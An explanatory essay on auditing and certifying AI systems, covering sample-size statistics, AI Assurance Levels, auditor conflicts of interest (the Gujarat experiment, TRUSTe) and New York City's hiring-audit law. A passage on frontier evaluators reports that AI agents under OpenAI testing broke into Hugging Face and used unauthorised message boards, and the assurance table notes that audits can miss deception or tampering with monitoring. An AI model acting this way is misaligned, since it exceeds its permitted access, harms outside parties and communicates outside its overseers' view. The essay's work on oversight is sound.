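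Even a good model can easily fail a test that allows no mistakes. If the triage model missed 0.5% of urgent patients, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake. A certifier can allow some mistakes by testing more patients, but has to choose the plan in advance. If the certifier planned for 299 patients but extended the test to 473 after seeing one miss, a model that really misses 1% would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. If the vendor could instead take a new 299-case test after each failure, the same model would have a better-than-even chance of passing within 14 attempts. This is a good reason to follow Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results.

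The measure must also suit the risk. Winter and colleagues give the example of an illness that 100 of 10,000 patients have. A model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every patient who is ill. The triage test has the opposite weakness, because a model that called every patient urgent would never miss an urgent one. The certifier therefore needs a second requirement that limits false alarms, tested on a separate sample of non-urgent patients.

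Each subgroup also needs its own sample. If 2% of urgent patients belong to a particular group, a random sample of 299 will include about six of them. Six correct answers are compatible with a miss rate as high as 39% in that group. To bring that upper limit below 1%, the certifier needs 299 patients from the group. Finding them by random sampling would take about 14,950 urgent patients. Deliberately sampling more from the group would require far fewer. Nessler and colleagues accept this if the certifier adjusts the overall result and can justify the adjustment mathematically.

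### When the sample misleads

The 3/n rule works only if the cases are independent and representative. Suppose all 299 patients came from day shifts, but a fifth of urgent patients arrive at night, when the model misses 10% of them. The certificate would put the miss rate below 1%, but the true rate would be at least 2%. Adding more daytime patients would make the figure look more precise without correcting the error.

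Cases that resemble each other cause a similar problem. TÜV Austria's auditors have found images from a single video split between the training and test sets, which means the model was trained on near-copies of test images. Near-copies within the test set also make the test less informative. Suppose a model is tested on 300 scans from ten patients. If it tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test effectively has ten cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is 26% even if the model makes no errors.

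Nessler and colleagues therefore want certifiers to draw the test cases after training has finished, and to keep all information about them from the developers. They reject a fixed official test set because once a certificate has commercial value, information about the test will sooner or later leak into training. Each retest therefore requires a full set of new cases. If the hospital's vendor updated the triage model every month and the certifier repeated the 299-case test each time, the hospital would have to supply cases from 3,588 new urgent patients a year.

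### Report, certificate and withdrawal

TÜV Austria's report lists what the auditors examined, how they checked it and what they found, including the points in the system's favour. It classes each failure as substantial or non-substantial. The developer must fully meet some requirements to receive a certificate. For example, it must evaluate the model on a separate test set after development ends, and from level 2 upward it must also try the model on entirely new data under safe and realistic conditions. Outsiders must supervise that trial only from level 3 upward. The 2021 catalogue stopped at level 2, so a developer could run the trial itself and show the auditors the documentation.

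Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before the report is final, and would record any objections the company has. They also want the report to state what the audit excluded and why. For example, a reader of a triage certificate should be able to learn that the auditors left out night shifts, and whether they did so because the hospital refused access.

TÜV Austria's certificate lasts three years, with a monitoring audit every year and after major changes. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for an organisation's management of AI also lasts three years, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Three years is a long time for a learned model, so Winter and colleagues do not allow the developer to alter it once it is certified. Even a small update requires a follow-up audit, though usually a shorter one than the first.

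A frozen model can still get worse if its surroundings change. The inputs might change, for example if a new housing estate brings the hospital more young children than before. The right answers might also change, for example if a new disease makes a familiar symptom more dangerous. Schweighofer and colleagues report that developers often fail to detect either kind of change. Software can monitor for some of these changes, and Benbouzid and colleagues suggest computing a chosen measure after every batch of inputs and recording when it falls below a threshold. But some failures never appear in the records. If the model wrongly sends a patient home and she goes to another hospital, the first hospital may never find out.

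Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, the safety settings and the way people use the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone had reviewed the change. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If the threshold is too low, certifiers will constantly be reviewing harmless updates, while a threshold that is too high will leave certificates valid for systems they no longer describe accurately.

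### What the four AI Assurance Levels allow an auditor to conclude

Even a sound test is reliable only if the company handed over the real model and complete records. The table lists the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers. Its dates and costs are rough estimates made in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness and cost |
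|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; selected documents; a few key staff | A three-week test found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Feasible; $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate: several months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; decision records; staff across the company | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret models | Expected by mid-2026; $1 million or more |
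| AAL-3, high: several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

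Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call AAL-1 an audit. They include it because it provides more evidence than self-assessment, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier developers, with AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-2, auditors also check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which makes it harder for the company to report only its best results.

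AAL-3 and AAL-4 are difficult largely because the auditor has to show that certain things did not happen. An auditor can confirm a training run from its records, but to show that there were no others, the auditor has to account for the company's computing power. At AAL-4, auditors would also have to assume that the company might falsify those accounts. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think it might eventually help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

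The levels describe how much access an auditor has, not how many cases the auditor tests, so a buyer needs to know both. An AAL-1 auditor could run a flawless 2,995-case test on records that the company had secretly edited. Even with full access, an AAL-3 auditor could test too few cases to say much about a small group of users.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as issuing refunds or changing customers' records, instead of only giving answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers a certificate called AIUC-1 for these systems. Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, lists the certificate's six subjects as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

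The assessment starts with the client's riskiest agents, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst potential failures. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's policies, safeguards and tests, and helps close them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, most organisations finish in four to eight weeks. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report.

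According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC-1 requires a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls, and a retest every three months in which testers attack the agent to provoke failures. The retests happen four times as often as TÜV Austria's routine monitoring, and this frequency suits products that change constantly. Still, a fault that a vendor introduces the day after a test could affect customers for three months. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, describes the standard itself as "refreshed quarterly", so buyers should ask which edition an agent passed.

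The tests involve thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. These aren't a random sample of what customers ask, so passing 3,000 of them doesn't show that an agent fails less than 0.1% of the time, as the 3/n rule would imply for a random sample. The agent's failure rate in everyday use could be lower, because most customers aren't attacking it, or higher, because they make requests that no tester thought of. The scenarios are good for finding known weaknesses, which is probably what a buyer worried about attacks wants most.

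Some parts of the certificate may involve little testing. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises the controls against catastrophic misuse as "implement or document guardrails", which suggests that a company could satisfy them with paperwork. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls. The combination would give a buyer evidence about both the agent and the company that runs it.

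AIUC also insures agents. An insurer that has to pay when an agent fails has a strong reason to look for faults before certifying it. But AIUC helps clients fix the gaps it finds and then judges the result, so it is partly assessing its own advice.

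## Can an auditor be trusted when the audited company pays?

AIUC's clients choose it, pay it and can take their business elsewhere. Most auditors of machine-learning systems depend on their clients in the same way. This gives them a reason to be lenient, because an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose next year's contract.

A company that can choose its auditor can get a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the hiring vendor asks five auditors for draft findings, and each has an independent 20% chance of overlooking the warehouse jobs. The chance that at least one overlooks them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the vendor then commissions the final report from the auditor with the most favorable draft, it will usually get a clean audit that the auditor sincerely believes. This is like retaking the 299-case test until the model passes, but with a new auditor each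 time instead of a new sample.

How badly this distorts real audits is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

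Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. They chose about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

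1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced spot checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the spot checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

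Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors and found that 29% of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit. For airborne dust, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, most of them only just, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. The many readings just below the limit are especially suspicious, because an auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one that passes without looking too good to be true.

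Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which brought the rate down from 29% to about 5%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when their income no longer depended on the plant.

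Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, at plants that averaged 191 against a limit of 30. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to shut down. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine, but I would treat 0.21 as the upper end of a plausible range.

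The researchers tested all four parts as one package, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules just when the bonuses for accuracy began, which hints that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without spot checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and without assigned auditors, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency even if there were spot checks.

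### What carries over to machine learning

The ordinary Gujarat system already certified its auditors, rotated them and threatened to strike them off, yet it still produced false passes. A government could write the same rules for auditors of hiring software and get the same result. The problem also occurs outside pollution audits and outside India. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

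For the hiring model, spot checks should work even better than they did in Gujarat. A plant's emissions change from one week to the next, so an honest auditor and an honest checker can get different readings. Last year's job applications stay the same, so if the auditor reports a ratio of 0.90 for a stated set of jobs and the checker gets 0.57 from the same records, one of them has made a mistake.

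Spot checks work less well when the auditor has to decide what to look for. If an auditor thinks of testing warehouse jobs separately and the checker doesn't, paying auditors for agreement with the checker would penalise the better auditor. The same problem arises in searches for dangerous abilities in frontier models, where much of an auditor's value lies in trying something nobody else has tried. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits measurements with an agreed method, but it could do harm in the rest of an audit.

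Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, each visit took about a day, and more firms wanted to join than the experiment needed. An audit of a frontier developer can take months, and few organisations could do one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. That seems sensible, though it also gives auditors and clients more time to develop friendly relationships.

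The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment shows what happens when plants stop paying auditors, but not whether an industry would accept a levy to replace the fees. Gujarat's plants also had a reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An honest auditor may change very little if nobody can penalise the hiring vendor.

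### Seals that websites bought

Gujarat's audits were compulsory. Voluntary certificates have another weakness, because the companies that most need to look trustworthy may be the most eager to buy them.

In the 2000s, websites displayed privacy seals from TRUSTe, a certifier they paid. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites, signed up with a fresh email address at each one to count the junk mail, and installed the sites' downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without it, so a shopper with no other information should have trusted a site less if it had the seal.

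The comparison has some weaknesses. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor penalised practices that TRUSTe's privacy rules allowed, such as sending a great deal of email. Complex sites might also both want a seal and have more ways to fail the tests, but the gap remained when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because a certifier can require a company to rewrite its privacy policy and still certify it if it sends customers a lot of junk mail.

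TRUSTe's enforcement record makes the criticism easier to believe. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years and had not concluded that any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process, under an order that the FTC (2015) made final.

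Fees can't be the whole explanation, though. BBBOnLine, a rival seal, charged up to $7,000 a year, not much less than TRUSTe's maximum of $7,999. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to establish that its seal was a good sign, but it certainly wasn't as bad a sign as TRUSTe's. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what they said about themselves. But BBBOnLine's review was slow, and it eventually stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

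Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warned that certificates for machine-learning systems could repeat this history. They see promise in certification, but note that a seal scheme depends on its members' fees and so is reluctant to punish them. Members who dislike the rules can also leave for a less demanding seal. They also doubt that users pay much attention to seals. If users don't, companies would adopt a strict one only to avoid stricter regulation. But Edelman cites evidence that online merchants with seals could charge more. If buyers reward any seal without asking how strict it is, vendors have an incentive to pick the least strict.

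### Three arrangements at frontier developers

Some evaluators of frontier models don't charge fees. The best known is METR, a nonprofit whose policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments. Its work in 2026 is a good test of whether refusing fees is enough to make an auditor trustworthy.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible (Fortune, 2026). It then let two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.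 It needed the credits because the evidence included some 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for people to read in the time available.

The credits are less worrying than a fee of the same size, since METR could spend them only on the investigation. But they let OpenAI influence how thorough the work could be. They also led the investigators to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model made mistakes they caught late, and that its biases probably affected their impressions.

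OpenAI had more influence through the inquiry's scope. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which it had asked METR to add. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well OpenAI had investigated, or what happened after 13 July, when the agents were still compromising OpenAI's own systems. It therefore does not show whether OpenAI had been careless. To OpenAI's credit, it supplied far more transcripts when the investigators pointed out gaps, and invited them back twice.

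OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR kept the right to describe the terms, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

An auditor that takes no fee can still risk losing future invitations from companies. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

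Anthropic's arrangement goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-like access. A month earlier, the company had committed to stronger outside assessment and joined a White House accord with a similar pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Avoiding such dependence is hard when the team relies on Anthropic for equipment and workspace, although it could hardly get such deep access any other way.

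The first published results appeared in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but readers are in roughly the position of someone who sees a certificate without the audit report. METR still had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it did so prominently.

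SE Gyges's blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) had already argued that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office is in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, and adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The lack of authority seems to me the more serious problem. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. SE Gyges also suggests that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. I find that much harder to believe, because Anthropic let METR tell readers how much Anthropic had removed.

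OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI gave about $400,000 of credits | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | OpenAI, for any non-public information |
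| METR's access at Anthropic | METR's policy rules out a fee; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Anthropic described a broad role covering safety practices, incidents and training | Anthropic; METR can say when redactions matter |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | METR's policy rules out a fee for METR; it doesn't bind the other three | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | OpenAI, for confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

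Some of the strongest arguments for these arrangements come from organisations that stand to gain from them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) appeared while Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. It argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, because Wijk and colleagues also report that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The incident shows a need for earlier and deeper access, but a government inspector could have that access just as a private evaluator could. The same caution applies to accounting firms that recommend more assurance work.

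### Which remedies would help?

Reformers have proposed several ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | The company may still control access |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay doesn't depend on pleasing one client | Someone has to set the fees and collect them |
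| Accreditation | Incompetent auditors can't get work | The company picks among the accredited ones |
| A public overseer of auditors | Someone can inspect auditors' work and fine or ban them | The overseer needs staff who can tell good work from bad |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't move straight to a job with a client, or audit a recent employer | Fees and friendships |

Accreditation is the most popular of these, and probably the weakest on its own. California's legislature, for example, has passed a bill under which the state would certify independent verifiers of frontier models by January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Gujarat's auditors were also certified. Accreditation can keep out an auditor who doesn't know how to compute a selection ratio, but it does much less to stop one who knows how and chooses not to.

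Cooling-off periods address a narrower conflict of interest. An auditor who hopes to work for the vendor next year has a reason to be lenient this year, and a waiting period of, say, two years would weaken that incentive. Gujarat's three-year limit had a related purpose, but false passes were common anyway because an auditor who had to leave one plant still wanted a reputation that appealed to the next. For frontier models, a long waiting period could also exclude many of the people who understand the systems best, because so many have worked for a developer. I would start by separating advice from judgement. American law already restricts which other services an accounting firm can sell to a company it audits, and a similar rule would stop a certifier like AIUC from judging fixes it had helped make.

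In 2002, the United States set up a private nonprofit corporation to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may do these audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the American securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues said in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

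Assigned auditors and pooled fees address the source of the conflict, and they have the best evidence behind them when combined with spot checks. This combination looks practical for hiring software. A regulator could charge each vendor a fee according to its size, draw an auditor from an accredited list, and have a second auditor recompute a fifth of the results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access, and the second auditor couldn't recompute the results without them. In Gujarat, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of perhaps $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call those figures tentative. Nobody has made a similar estimate for hiring software, where the benefit would depend mostly on how many unfair rejections the audits prevented.

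Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes, which would work even if companies kept paying them. TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused, and it told users in its terms not to rely on the certificate. If a rejected applicant could sue a certifier that had never opened the warehouse records, the certifier would risk paying damages for its leniency. Certifiers might respond by certifying less, or by narrowing each certificate until it covered almost nothing.

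Pooling the fees would change little at frontier developers, because METR doesn't charge any. METR does need access, and only a law could stop a developer from withdrawing it. A law could also require evaluators to give a regulator the unredacted report. This would keep the redacted evidence from Anthropic's competitors while letting someone outside the company judge whether it supported the conclusions.

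## What happened when New York City made audits of hiring software compulsory?

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, but few employers have published one, and the published audits often reveal little about how an employer's own applicants fare. The requirement comes from Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

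The law and its rules, which the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets out, give an employer three main duties if it uses a covered tool to screen people for jobs or promotions:

1. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.
3. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

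The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer needn't offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, have a job with the employer or vendor, or have a financial stake in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, so the law leaves in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

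### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

In practice, the employer decides whether the law applies to its software. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, but only if the output "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

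Suppose the supermarket chain gives the hiring model's score a weight of 40%, and work experience and a recruiter's opinion 30% each. The law covers the model because its score has the largest weight. If another chain gives the same model's score 40% and the recruiter's opinion 60%, the law doesn't cover it, as long as the chain never uses the score to overrule the recruiter. An applicant to both chains could be scored by the same model but have the protection of an audit at only one.

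Applicants can't see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* calls claims of human involvement a loophole that many employers use. Some of those claims may be legally wrong, because the law still covers an employer if the score counts for more than any other single factor.

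### The required calculation

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 20 of 100 in another, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67. The auditor repeats this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

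A federal guideline, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method may be harming a group. The second group would reach 0.80 if the tool selected 24 of its members instead of 20. But the guideline is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other pass mark. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under the law, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

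### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. Choosing applicants by lottery would usually produce a ratio close to 1.00 if enough people applied. The ratio also does not show how many people applied. A tool that selects 6 of 20 people in one group and 2 of 10 in another has a ratio of 0.67, but selecting one more person from the second group would raise it to 1.00.

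An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's main worked example, the only ratio below 0.80 is for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 were selected. They make up 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The summary would still have to include their number and selection rate, from which a determined reader could calculate the ratio.

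For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. But employers often interview only the top few. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the women's interview rate is a quarter of the men's.

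The rules also allow an audit to pool data from several employers, as long as an employer that already uses the tool contributes its own records. The supermarket's ratio for its 1,000 male and 1,000 female warehouse applicants was 0.57. If the auditor added records from other employers, where the model selected 30% of 9,000 men and 30% of 9,000 women, the ratio would be 0.96. The supermarket could lawfully publish this better figure, even though it would not reflect the chances of the women who applied to its warehouses.

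Age, disability and pregnancy aren't part of the required audit at all.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the documents the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

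They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it probably underrepresents employers like the supermarket chain.

An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, so the study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for missing documents. The right-hand column below shows how the law's text applies to each.

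| Why the documents might be missing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a screening tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
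| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in the city. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

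### Why an employer might hide a bad result

The published results looked good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.80 by one count in the study, or about 4% by another. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, and perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fall below 0.80 for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then didn't publish the audit.

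The law gives employers a reason to hide their audits. A published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant sue, and the law doesn't protect an employer that publishes one. An employer that hides its audit risks a fine, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year, but they argue that lawsuits can cost much more. The settlement they cite was for $365,000, which is less than the maximum fine, so their argument is stronger if it rests on how unlikely a fine is when nobody can tell that an audit exists.

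The calculation may have changed since then. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement against disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group whatever the employer intended) contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. Employers may now worry less about federal regulators, but private lawsuits are still a concern.

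### How good are the published audits?

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits.

This result is compatible with nine in 386, although the two look very different. Each full audit produces 23 ratios under the city's categories: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If 3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of all audits would include at least one. So an applicant who hears that nearly all ratios are above 0.80 can't conclude that nearly all tools have every ratio above it.

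A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much the missing data could matter by assuming that all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to one group. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the true selection rate is between s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

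In the earlier example, the second group had 100 applicants and the tool selected 20. If another 50 applicants didn't give their race, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 20/150 to 70/150, or 13% to 47%. With the first group's rate still at 30%, the impact ratio could range from 0.44 to 1.56. If the auditor also reported that the tool had selected 15 of the 50, the range would narrow to 0.49 to 1.01. The law requires auditors to report the number of unknown applicants, but not how many of them the tool selected.

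By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to the same group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The rules allow artificial test data when there aren't enough real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Another gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

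### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company can commit several. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the violations as concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Both write for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

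All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review can't show how many other employers were using covered tools without one. The department had a formal workbook for these reviews and access to help from the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither. That probably explains much of the difference between one and 17.

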